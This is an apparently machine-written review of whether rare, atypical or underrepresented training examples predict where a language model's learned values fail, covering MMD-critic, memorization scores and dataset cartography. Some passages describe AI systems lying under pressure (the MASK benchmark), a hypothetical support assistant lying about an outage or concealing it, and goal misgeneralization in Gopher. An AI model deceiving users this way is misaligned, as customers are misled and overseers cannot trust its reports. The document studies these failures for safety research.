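# Using atypical and underrepresented examples to locate where learned values generalize badly

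## What the question means and what would count as a prediction

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of writing, in a stage called pretraining. A pretrained model contains a lot of information but does not behave consistently. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with ten more questions. Developers therefore train it further, on smaller and more carefully chosen data, to answer helpfully, refuse some requests and keep to standards such as honesty. Users then bring it situations that those data did not contain, such as other languages, new tools and pressure to lie.

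Researchers want to know whether they can use the later training data to predict where the trained behaviour will fail. Examples that resemble few others, and kinds of user who seldom appear, are a natural place to look because the model has had little practice with them. Whether this works has to be tested, and the answer depends on how one defines "unusual", "fail" and "predict".

Training instils learned values, which are stable patterns in what a model favours or refuses. Researchers measure them through what the model does, and the term implies nothing about inner wishes. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), for example, put 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration, to a model, and a second model classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. A model's value on a topic was the average share of each stance.

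### How training shapes behaviour

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. The developer pairs prompts with answers worth imitating, and training on these pairs, called the fine-tuning data, adjusts the model until it tends to produce answers of that kind. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented models, lists about 2.27 million prompts for the smaller of its two reasoning models. About 753,000 of them came from a single source of mathematics problems, and 290, roughly one in 7,800, concerned the model's own identity.

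Each item of preference data holds a prompt, two answers and a label for the better answer. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) explains that such data are appealing because a person can often tell which of two answers is safer or more helpful without being able to write the ideal one. The labels can also come from a rule. For *Olmo 3*, the developers built 200,000 pairs by taking the preferred answer from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model.

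A developer can use such pairs in two ways. One is to train a reward model, a separate model that learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well, usually with a penalty for straying far from where it started. The other is direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor this loop, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the starting model.

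Bhatia and colleagues followed models through training and found that, of these stages, supervised fine-tuning had the most influence on the models' values, and that it acted early. When they fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the rise in the first 9% of training. Training on a common preference dataset moved the models less, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed the same values. Even so, one method raised support on climate change by 27 points, and pairs built to differ in values did reshape the model. Fine-tuning data are therefore a sensible place to look for warnings. Checking preference data means comparing the two answers in each pair, because the contrast between them can be absent even when both look ordinary.

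### Four things that "unusual" runs together

Calling an example unusual requires a measure of similarity. The common tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or image, computed so that similar items lie close together. An example far from all the others then counts as atypical, but which examples these are depends on the embedding. If one embedding groups customer messages by topic and another by tone, a furious request for a refund will be ordinary in the first and isolated in the second. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of methods that explain models through examples, stress that the choice of space in which similarity is measured matters a great deal. A person may think two red, round objects are similar because of their colour, while the model relies on their shape.

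Suppose an internet provider trains a support assistant to be honest with customers, even when that means losing a sale. Its training conversations may be unusual in four different ways.

An atypical example is a valid conversation that differs from most others in the training set. For instance, a lighthouse keeper asks whether a company's router will work over a satellite link, and the reference answer is that the company has never tried it. This conversation may be the best one in the set for teaching a model what to do when the honest answer is "we don't know".

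An underrepresented group makes up a smaller share of the training data than of use. Suppose Portuguese speakers write 1% of the training conversations and 15% of the messages after launch. Their conversations may all look ordinary and sit close together in the embedding, each with many near neighbours, so a method that searches for isolated points could miss all of them. To detect the shortfall, someone has to compare the training data with figures on actual or expected use.

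A mislabelled example trains a model towards the wrong answer. For example, a customer asks whether last night's outage is over, and the recorded answer is yes although the fault log shows that it is continuing. In preference data, the equivalent is a label that marks a reassuring false answer as better than an unwelcome true one. The text can be as typical as any other in the dataset, because only the match between question and answer is wrong.

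An absent situation never occurs in the training data. For example, perhaps no training conversation has the company telling the assistant to keep quiet about an outage. The assistant has then learned to be honest only where nobody with authority over it wanted otherwise, and its training has never included a case where "tell customers the truth" and "do what the company wants" conflict.

This confusion matters because the remedies differ. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) makes a similar distinction between wrong labels, inputs from outside the intended data, and rare but valid cases. Foreign inputs are candidates for removal, while rare valid cases should usually stay, and the developer may want more of them. Yet detection methods often return just one number for each example, and an outlier is an example whose number puts it far from most of the data.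 The paper compared 13 scoring methods in over 14,000 set-ups, mostly on small images of digits and everyday objects. Random wrong labels and wholly unrelated images were much easier to detect than atypical examples, and no method could identify which kind of problem a dataset contained. Text may behave differently, but a developer who deletes every outlier from the support data risks removing valid rare cases like the lighthouse keeper along with the bad data.

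Situations missing from the data are harder to find, because ranking the existing examples cannot reveal them. An atypical conversation might remind someone of a related gap, but finding gaps requires comparing the data with a description of the intended use, including who will write, in which languages, with what tools, and under whose instructions. Zhao argues more generally that one must specify a plausible family of settings before saying anything about performance on new data. A family that is too wide makes the task impossible, while one that is too narrow may omit the change that matters.

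European law takes much the same approach to high-risk systems, which probably wouldn't include a broadband helpdesk. The AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 10* text as of July 2026, requires developers to identify gaps in their data, and how representative the data must be depends on the system's intended purpose and setting. Only part of the act applies so far, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline shows it taking full effect in 2028.

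*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a small experiment in which a missing kind of example led a model to generalize badly. Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, was given ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates sums such as "j + o − 6" after asking the user for the unknown values. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. The model handled sums with one or three unknowns well. Given "6 + 2", which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer, although its written instructions told it to give the value once it knew all the variables. Because all ten samples had the same number of unknowns, ranking them by how atypical they were would not have revealed the problem. Listing the sums that users might type would have shown that the samples included none without unknowns.

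### Failures of competence and failures of learned values

Gopher could add 6 and 2, but it behaved as if it had picked up a preference for asking at least one question first, and it pursued that preference capably. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contrasted it with the more familiar failure in which a system does nothing sensible in a new setting. Shah and colleagues made the contrast usable by adding the condition that the model must have been able to do the intended task in the new setting. They judge this by whether a better prompt or a little extra training quickly produces the right behaviour.

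The support assistant could send a customer the same false message, that the outage is over, because of either kind of failure. It has failed in competence if it misread the fault log, whereas a learned value has failed if it read the log correctly and lied because the customer was about to cancel.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates lies from factual errors by asking a model about the same fact twice. For each of 1,500 test items, it first put the model in a situation that rewarded a false statement, then asked about the fact neutrally to find out what the model took to be true. A statement counted as a lie if it contradicted the model's own neutral answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means identical order) but less honest (−0.60).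 The models date from early 2025 or before, and they come from different companies, so they differ in many ways besides size. Still, the two measures moved in opposite directions, so a signal that forecasts factual errors cannot be assumed to forecast lies.

General improvement won't necessarily help either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans ahead using a learned picture of the world and a learned standard of what is good. If the standard is biased, a better picture of the world makes the system more skilled at pursuing the wrong goal.

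In practice, failures of values and failures of competence are often hard to separate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that a wrong goal in a real setting frequently comes with failures of competence, and that nobody can yet show conclusively which goal a system has learned. Many experiments on unusual data measure classification errors, which are failures of competence. These experiments can suggest methods for studying learned values, but they are only indirect evidence about those values.

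### Three conditions for a prediction

A dataset of two million examples contains something odd to match almost any failure. After the support assistant lies to a customer about an outage, an investigator who searches the training data for a strange conversation about outages will very likely find one. That conversation may help explain the lie, but finding it afterward is not a prediction. So the first question about each case is whether the researchers computed the signal before the failure was known, or at least without using any information about it.

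The failure should also occur off-distribution, on inputs unlike the training data in topic, format, language, task or situation. New support conversations of the usual kind test how well the assistant learned what it was trained on, but not whether it stays honest in Portuguese or when told to conceal something.

Finally, the signal must beat simple baselines, meaning guesses that need no insight into the data. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict from fine-tuning data whether a model will start to misbehave, including through emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples). It uses seven baselines, ranging from trivial ones, such as always answering "no", to ones that are harder to beat, such as how often the same kind of misbehaviour appeared in earlier training runs, or whether most other models went wrong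 on the same data. For claims about rarity, an obvious baseline is the number of examples in each group. If an outlier score succeeds only because it picks out wrong labels, its success does not show that unusualness predicts bad generalization.

Baselines matter most when failures are uncommon. In the test set of Chen and colleagues, the base rate of failure is about 22%, so a forecaster who always predicts "no failure" is right 78% of the time. An accuracy figure means little without that base rate. To address this, Chen and colleagues also score forecasts on a resampled set in which half the cases are failures, so always predicting "no failure" is right only 50% of the time.

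Another remedy is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose the support assistant faces five new situations and lies in two of them. A signal had scored those two at 9 and 5, and the other three at 7, 3 and 1. The failure has the higher score in five of the six pairings of a failure with a non-failure (the exception is 5 against 7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

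A signal with a respectable AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a signal flags 70% of failures and 30% of everything else. Among 1,000 situations with a 22% failure rate, it raises 388 flags, of which 154 are correct. If the failure rate is 2%, it raises 308 flags, of which 14 are correct. Whether the signal is worth using depends on how hard flags are to check and how harmful missed failures are.

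Some studies forecast the size of a change instead of a yes or no, and usually report R-squared, which compares the forecasts with guessing the average every time. Suppose the assistant's honesty rate drops by 0, 10, 20 and 30 points in four new settings. Guessing the average, 15, gives squared errors totaling 500. Forecasts of 5, 10, 15 and 30 give squared errors totaling 50, a tenth as much, so R-squared is 0.9. A value of 0 means the forecasts were no better than guessing the average. R-squared can fall below 0 on new cases, so a score from the cases used to fit the forecaster is weak evidence of how well it predicts new ones.

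## MMD-critic: prototypes and the examples they leave out

Someone studying a large dataset can read only a few of its examples. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) argues that typical examples rarely convey what a complex dataset contains. Its method, MMD-critic, therefore produces two short lists of real examples. Prototypes are chosen to represent many other examples, and criticisms are examples that the prototypes represent badly.

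Criticisms give "atypical example" an exact meaning, and a developer can list them before training a model. They are therefore an obvious candidate for an early warning of failures, although Kim and colleagues designed them to help people understand data.

### Choosing the prototypes

The method starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two examples are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between the two examples, measured on raw data such as pixels or on embeddings. It equals 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. It falls faster when γ is larger, so with a large γ (a narrow kernel), only near-duplicates count as similar.

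Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses the kernel to measure how much two collections differ. The squared MMD between a dataset and its prototypes is the average similarity within the dataset, plus the average similarity among the prototypes, minus twice the average similarity between dataset examples and prototypes. The averages cover all pairs, including each example paired with itself. The squared MMD is 0 when the prototypes have the same make-up as the dataset in every respect the kernel measures.

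Suppose the internet provider's support assistant has 20 training messages: nine about bills, nine about slow connections and two about satellite links. Similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. The prototypes are one message about bills and one about slow connections.

- Within the dataset, 81 + 81 + 4 = 166 of the 400 pairs match, an average of 0.415.
- Among the prototypes, two of the four pairs match, an average of 0.5.
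- Between the dataset and the prototypes, 18 of the 40 pairs match, an average of 0.45.

The squared MMD is 0.415 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.015.

Trying every possible set of prototypes would take too long on a real dataset, so MMD-critic builds the set greedily, each time adding the example that gives the lowest squared MMD. Here a first prototype about bills gives 0.515, compared with 1.215 for one about satellites. Adding a message about slow connections then lowers it to 0.015, while adding a satellite message would lower it only to 0.365. The first two prototypes therefore come from the two large groups. A third would make the match worse (0.071 at best), because three equally weighted prototypes cannot closely match a split of 45%, 45% and 10%.

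Kim and colleagues proved that the greedy shortcut achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement, provided the kernel meets certain strict conditions. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides for a machine learning reading group, gave a version in which the maximum similarity allowed between two different examples is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of the dataset's size. For 20 messages the limit is 1/8,757. The support example far exceeds this limit, and under a kernel that did satisfy it, practically all messages would count as unrelated.

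### Choosing the criticisms

MMD-critic computes a witness function to find what the prototypes leave out. An example's witness value is its average similarity to the dataset minus its average similarity to the prototypes. Positive values mark kinds of examples that the prototypes underrepresent, and negative values mark kinds that they overrepresent.

A message about bills has a witness value of 9/20 − 1/2 = −0.05, and so does one about slow connections. A satellite message has a value of 2/20 − 0 = +0.10. MMD-critic selects criticisms with large absolute values, so the first criticism is a satellite message.

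If a developer asked for two criticisms, choosing by witness value alone would return both satellite messages, and the second would add nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore added a diversity term, the logarithm of the determinant of the table of similarities among the criticisms. For two examples with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so the term is 0 if they have nothing in common and falls without limit as they become identical. In the support example, this term forces the second criticism to come from one of the large groups, which the prototypes already represent fairly well. An example can therefore be chosen as a criticism without being atypical.

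The witness function can also give higher values to small groups without a prototype than to isolated examples. A message that resembles no other, such as the lighthouse keeper's question, is similar only to itself, so in a dataset of two million its witness value is one two-millionth. If 20,000 of the two million conversations were in Portuguese, all alike and without a prototype, each would have a witness value of 0.01. MMD-critic could therefore find a cluster that a search for isolated points would miss. The diversity term favors isolated examples because they resemble none of the other criticisms, and the balance between the two terms depends on the data and the kernel.

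A developer who found the Portuguese cluster would still not know it was underrepresented, because the prototypes come from the same training data. The developer could instead compute the witness function between a sample of real messages, 15% of them in Portuguese, and the training data. Portuguese messages would score 0.15 − 0.01 = +0.14, which directly measures the shortfall.

A later method, *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017), makes that sort of comparison easier by letting prototypes from one dataset represent another. It also gives each prototype its own weight and treats the examples with the least weight, or those farthest from the prototypes, as criticisms. In the support example, three prototypes with weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 would reduce the squared MMD to zero, and the small weight would mark the satellite message as a criticism. When the dataset it had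 to represent contained only images of one handwritten digit, almost all the images ProtoDash picked from a mixed collection were of that digit.

### What the original experiments tested

Kim and colleagues first tested MMD-critic on the USPS collection of 9,298 handwritten digits, using the standard split with 7,291 for training. They built a classifier that used only the prototypes, not the criticisms, and gave each new image the label of its most similar prototype. Its error rate was similar to or lower than those of classifiers built with two older ways of choosing prototypes, and it did particularly well with only a few prototypes.

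The paper also applies the method to photographs of dog breeds, using embeddings from an image classifier. The criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. The paper describes the costume pictures as "unusual, but potentially frequent", so a poorly represented example may still matter a good deal in use.

The evidence that criticisms are useful comes from a pilot study with people. For each question, participants looked at six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and decided which group a new picture belonged to. They saw the groups in one of four ways.

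| What participants saw | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Full set of images | 56% | 1.86 |
| Randomly chosen images | 55% | 1.31 |

Every condition except the full set used the same number of images, so the criticisms did not help merely by giving people more to look at. But the study had only four participants, who each answered 21 questions, including three practice questions at the start. That leaves 72 answers across four conditions, so the gap between the top two rows is roughly two answers. Jitkrittum raised the small sample as a concern, and Kim and colleagues report three participants, not four, in the slides for their talk.

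The peer reviewers, whose reports NIPS (2016) published with the paper, also found gaps in its comparisons. One wrote that the selection of criticisms looked like outlier detection, yet the paper didn't compare it with any existing outlier method. Another pointed out that people might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms. Kim and colleagues listed a human experiment comparing MMD-critic with outlier methods as future work.

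### Training a classifier on the criticisms

Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2017), in *MARGIN*, connected criticisms more closely to generalization by training on them. Their method, also called MARGIN, links each image to its nearest neighbours. For each image, it removes the image and its neighbours from the dataset, then measures how much adding the image back changes the MMD. It selects as criticisms the images for which this change differs sharply from their neighbours'.

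They then trained simple classifiers on the USPS digits, using only criticisms as training data. They expected criticisms to be the least helpful training examples, because these often include borderline cases, outliers and images from thinly sampled regions, so they treated a higher test error as the better result. MARGIN's criticisms led to significantly higher errors than MMD-critic's.

The experiment shows that a classifier trained only on atypical digits performs poorly, but not which digits a classifier trained on the whole dataset would misread. To test whether criticisms predict those errors, one could list the criticisms, train on the whole dataset, and check whether errors on new images fell near the criticisms more often than near randomly chosen examples. Scoring by test error would also favor a selection method that returned only mislabelled images, because training on them would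 produce very high errors.

Anirudh and colleagues treated mislabelling as a separate problem, scoring each example by the share of its neighbours that carry a different label rather than by how unusual its wording was. They flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,138 emails marked as spam or legitimate. Checking the 30% of emails with the highest scores recovered nearly 95% of the flipped labels, while checking a random 30% would recover about 30%.

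### Why a criticism is not yet a predicted failure

MMD-critic doesn't use a trained model or its errors. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) therefore classes it as a "before the model" method, which analyses only the dataset. If a developer trains two support assistants on the same conversations and only one turns out honest, the list of criticisms is the same for both.

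*Statistical Model Criticism Using Kernel Two Sample Tests* had earlier used the witness function to compare a statistical model with the data it was meant to describe. Large values showed where the model misrepresented the data. MMD-critic replaces the model with the prototypes, so a large value shows where a few examples summarize the dataset poorly. A model trained on the full dataset need not share that flaw.

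Rare kinds of example may still be hard for a model, since it has had little practice with them, but rarity alone doesn't determine difficulty. The support assistant may answer the rare satellite questions honestly because it learned from hundreds of other conversations to admit what it doesn't know, and it may lie about bills, the most common topic, because the training answers on bills were evasive. To tell these cases apart, someone has to look at what the model does. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) proposes using prototypes and criticisms to examine a model's behaviour on both typical and atypical examples. Other methods start from a trained model's errors instead.

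MMD-critic selects criticisms only from the dataset, so they cannot include a situation that is missing from it, such as an order to conceal an outage.

The list also depends heavily on the kernel. In the support example, if a very narrow kernel makes every message similar only to itself, all 18 messages that are not prototypes have a witness value of 0.05, and the ranking is meaningless. If a very wide kernel makes every pair of messages fully similar, all the values are 0. If the embedding sorts the messages by tone instead of topic, and ten are polite and ten are angry, one prototype of each kind represents the dataset perfectly, and the satellite questions don't stand out.

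The number of prototypes also matters. With five, the greedy procedure picks two messages about bills, two about slow connections and one about satellites. The other satellite message still has the largest absolute witness value, but the value is now −0.10. It is now a criticism because the prototypes overrepresent its group.

A developer who builds a classifier from the prototypes can choose these settings by measuring the classifier's errors, but someone who only wants a list of atypical examples can't check the settings this way. In their slides, Kim and colleagues list the effect of the kernel as future work, along with kernels that depend on a trained model, which could help evaluate that model.

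### Uses on language-model training data

Five searches of arXiv returned no study that applied MMD-critic or ProtoDash to fine-tuning or preference data, though such studies may exist elsewhere. The most closely related studies inspect fine-tuning data or select a useful subset of it, but none tests whether poorly represented examples predict misbehaviour.

*Visualizing Linguistic Diversity of Text Datasets Synthesized by Large Language Models* (2023) comes closest to the original purpose of criticisms. It presents LinguisticLens, a tool that groups the examples in a dataset by wording, grammar or embedding. In one case, the researchers used a language model to expand five to ten handwritten examples into 500 for fine-tuning a dialogue model. The clustering left a final group of examples that did not fit any other group. The paper notes that such outliers may be beneficial and lets the user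 decide what to do with them.

The more recent *ICLHerd* (Wen and Mou, 2026) is the closest to MMD-critic mathematically. It uses squared MMD and a greedy search to choose fine-tuning examples for a particular task. For each of five tasks, including mathematics and summarization, it selected 10,000 examples from a pool of about 5.8 million to resemble a small sample of the task, with a penalty for examples similar to those already chosen. A small Qwen3 model fine-tuned on the selections averaged 36.2 points, against 26.5 with random selections and 32.8 with the best competing method. *ICLHerd* does not use the remaining examples or produce a list of criticisms.

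The experiments do show that results depend heavily on the kernel. On grade-school mathematics problems, the model scored 47.8 with a kernel based on plain distance and 58.9 with a Gaussian one. Wen and Mou then varied the width of their preferred kernel, which compares the directions of embeddings. Of the six widths they tried, the one that gave the best score in mathematics (58.8) gave the worst on questions in seven languages (43.1, below the 48.3 from random selection). The widest kernel gave a score of 60.8 on those questions. Narrow kernels behave much like a rule that picks the closest single match, and on the multilingual task that rule selected purely English examples. A poorly chosen width could similarly leave other languages out of a list of criticisms.

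By contrast, *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (2024) used a Gaussian kernel to measure the variety of fine-tuning datasets and reports that the kernel's width was not critical as long as the procedure ran properly. The two findings are compatible because measuring the variety of a whole dataset is a different task from ranking individual examples.

Wen and Mou also ran, in effect, a language-model version of the MARGIN test. One of their comparison methods selected the examples to which the original model had assigned the lowest probability. Training on these cut the mathematics score to 13.6, compared with 40.3 for a random selection, but raised the score on a reading test from 8.1 to 16.7. Wen and Mou attribute both results to the selected examples often having very short answers, which suited the reading test but undermined step-by-step working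 in mathematics. Selecting unusual examples therefore had a large effect, but apparently because it picked out short answers.

The choice of embedding may matter as much as the kernel. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) compared several ways of representing fine-tuning examples. Similarity to the target task consistently predicted the fine-tuned model's performance only when the representations were based on gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's parameters. This gives some support for using kernels that depend on the model, but a representation that predicts performance on chosen tasks may not predict whether a model stays honest.

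If the embedding of preference data covered only the prompts, swapping every label would leave the criticisms unchanged, even though it would reverse what the model was trained to prefer. A useful kernel would have to represent how the two answers differ and which one was preferred.

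## Image and text classifiers: rare examples and the groups that fail

Most careful measurements of rare training examples come from classifiers, models that pick one label from a fixed list. Every test item has a known right answer, so researchers can count errors exactly, and small classifiers take so little compute that researchers can train them thousands of times. Classifier mistakes, such as calling a boot a sneaker, are only indirect evidence about learned values, but classifiers allow much more direct tests of whether rarity leads to failure.

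### How one rare image affects another

Classifiers usually fit their training data almost perfectly, including mislabeled pictures, even though memorizing a wrong label cannot help them classify new pictures. Vitaly Feldman proposed the long-tail theory in 2019 to explain this. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) restated the theory and tested it.

The theory treats each class as a mixture of subgroups so different from one another that a model must see a member of a subgroup to classify that subgroup well. Pictures of buses might include thousands of city buses and a single bus converted into a library. A few subgroups are large and a great many are tiny, but the tiny ones together make up a significant share of all pictures, and many of them have only one member in the training set. The training procedure cannot distinguish the library bus from a mislabelled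 lorry, because nothing else in the data supports either label. It will misclassify other library buses unless it learns all such isolated labels, including some useless ones. Feldman showed that, for typical long-tailed data, ignoring isolated labels significantly reduces accuracy when there are fewer training examples than subgroups.

Testing this requires a measure of how far a model learned an example by heart. The memorization score of a training example is the chance that a model labels it correctly after training on the full dataset, minus the chance that it does so after training on everything except that example:

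mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

The influence score makes the same comparison for a different picture. It measures how much adding picture i to the training set changes the chance of labelling test picture j correctly.

Leaving out one picture at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data, with 4,000 models for CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and 2,000 for ImageNet (about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes). Each CIFAR-100 picture was therefore in the training data of about 2,800 models and missing from about 1,200. If 95% of the models trained on a picture label it correctly, and 20% of the others do, its memorization score is the difference, 0.75. They used the same runs to compute all the influence scores.

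On ImageNet, about 32% of the training pictures had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The gap is small, but the high-scoring pictures include mislabelled and hopelessly ambiguous ones, so one might have expected removing them to do less harm than removing pictures at random.

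Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of pictures from the same class in which a memorized training picture (one with a memorization score of at least 0.25) raised the chance of correctly classifying a test picture by at least 0.15. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as an easy comparison.

| Collection | Pairs | Test pictures affected | Share of test set | Affected by only one training picture |
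|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test pictures depended on a single training picture, as the theory predicts. When the researchers removed the training pictures in the CIFAR-100 pairs, accuracy on the 888 affected test pictures fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.54 points, and the affected pictures accounted for 2.38 of them, so the memorized pictures had helped with almost nothing except similar test pictures. Influence scores above 0.4 nearly always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session, but more than 80% of the scores were below 0.4.

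Models nearly always classify a picture correctly after training on it, so a picture's memorization score is roughly the share of models that misclassified it when it was left out of their training data. This makes the score a better guide to likely errors than distance from other examples, but it doesn't measure how models would do on kinds of pictures that the dataset lacks. The test pictures also came from the same collections as the training pictures, so the experiment did not measure failure off-distribution.

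In a faster version of the method, Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its embeddings, and retrained only the final layer on each random subset. This cut training time by a factor of 720, but it found only 38 pictures with a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. It missed so many because the first network had already learned to place the memorized pictures close to others of their class. For the same reason, searching a fine-tuned language model's own embeddings for outliers might miss the examples it had to learn individually. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of vision models in scientific fields, reduces computation differently, by testing for memorization only among the hardest 5% of training examples.

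*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested the theory by penalizing memorization while training a model on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have few pictures. The model failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training pictures. The penalty sometimes helped with larger classes and sometimes did not. Whether a small group fails therefore depends on the training method as well as the group's size. Feldman and Zhang had warned that techniques that limit memorization, including some for protecting privacy, will do the most harm to underrepresented groups, and they expected techniques for shrinking models to have a similar effect.

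Some evidence from a simplified setting also suggests that rare examples help models generalize off-distribution. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) simulated a linear model with 1,000 training examples and 10,000 features, many of which appeared only once. The model's error on rare features was roughly proportional to the noise in the data, and its error on off-distribution test data stayed small. In this setting, a single example of a rare feature can be enough if it is clean, but any noise in it affects every later prediction that uses the feature.

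### Telling rare examples from wrong ones

The memorization score cannot be used to distinguish valid but atypical examples, such as the library bus, from noisy ones, such as the mislabelled lorry. *APEX* (2026), reviewing earlier work, explains that models learn the two kinds differently, and that uncertainty is reducible for atypical examples but not for noisy ones.

Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, tried to separate them by comparing five measures of how well a dataset represents a picture:

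- **Adversarial robustness:** how much someone must alter the picture before the model changes its answer.
- **Holdout retraining:** how much the model's output changes when it continues training on a second set of pictures that excludes this one.
- **Ensemble agreement:** how closely many separately trained models agree about the picture.
- **Model confidence:** how sure those models are of their answers, on average.
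- **Private training:** how much the trainers can blur the effect of individual examples, a technique for protecting privacy, before models stop classifying the picture reliably.

On MNIST, two other small datasets and ImageNet, the five measures correlated strongly. Agreement and confidence matched most closely, which is unsurprising because both come from the outputs of an ensemble. The measures also matched human judgement. In a study with 400 people and over 100,000 images, participants mostly chose pictures with poor scores as the worst examples of a class. Participants agreed more on bad examples than on good ones. When 50 of them saw identical grids of nine pictures, agreement was 80% on the worst picture and 27% on the best, compared with 11% expected by chance.

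The occasional disagreements between measures were more useful. Carlini and colleagues looked for pictures that the ensemble classified with high confidence but that scored badly on private training and on the two measures of distance from the boundary between classes (adversarial robustness and holdout retraining). Among the "shirts" in a collection of clothing pictures, they found items that looked like dresses, shorts and T-shirts. They call these memorized exceptions, and many appear to be ambiguous or mislabelled. They then looked for pictures that scored badly only on private training. In MNIST, they found every handwritten 1 with serifs, a small but valid group that they call an uncommon submode.

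The logic is that private training blurs out what a model can learn only from a few examples, so the model fails on both the serif 1s and the dress-like shirts. Ordinary training places the serif 1s well inside their class but leaves the dress-like shirts near the edge of theirs. Comparing the two kinds of training is a promising answer to the problem Seedat and colleagues met, that no single scoring method could identify what was wrong with a dataset. But Carlini and colleagues mostly judged the two groups by looking at them. They did not mix deliberately mislabeled pictures with rare valid ones and count how many of each the procedure sorted correctly.

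In one study, models trained only on well-represented pictures lost little accuracy overall, and almost all of the loss fell on outliers in the test set. This does not establish that rarity predicts errors, because the study ranked test pictures by adversarial robustness, which measures how close a picture is to the point where the model changes its answer. The model is likely to misclassify pictures near that point whether or not they are rare. A measure of rarity computed without the model would have made a fairer test.

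The value of training on outliers also depended on the task and the amount of data. On MNIST, training on the 5,000 least typical digits gave nearly 99% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best 5,000 pictures came from the middle of the typicality range and gave 77%. Outliers gave higher accuracy than typical pictures on CIFAR-10 only when the training set had more than about 20,000 pictures. Many of the CIFAR-10 outliers were misleading or wrong, and a small dataset has few other examples to offset them.

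### Sorting examples by how training goes

Most developers can't train thousands of models. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that needs only one training run. After each pass through the training data, the method records the probability that the classifier gives to each example's correct label. An example's confidence is the average of these probabilities, and its variability is their standard deviation.

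Three invented examples, each with five passes, show the main patterns:

| Type of example | Probability of the correct label after each pass | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.85, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Hard to learn | 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

An example is "ambiguous" here if the model's predictions for it fluctuated. The text may be clear to a person, and the example need not be rare. This measure reflects the model's difficulty with an example, whereas MMD-critic selects criticisms without using a trained model.

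Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped four English datasets with RoBERTa-large, a language model they trained as a classifier. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two names or nouns fits a blank in a sentence. In SNLI and MultiNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another. QNLI is a sentence-level question-answering task. The researchers then trained new models on one third of each dataset, chosen in different ways, and tested them on off-distribution data. These data came from independent collections or, for QNLI, from a set built to mislead models trained on such data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

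| Training data | Off-distribution test | All data | Random third | Hardest third | Most ambiguous third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | WSC | 86.0 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| SNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 61.8 | 60.4 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| MultiNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 65.0 | 64.6 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| QNLI | Adversarial SQuAD | 81.7 | 78.3 | 83.3 | 83.9 |

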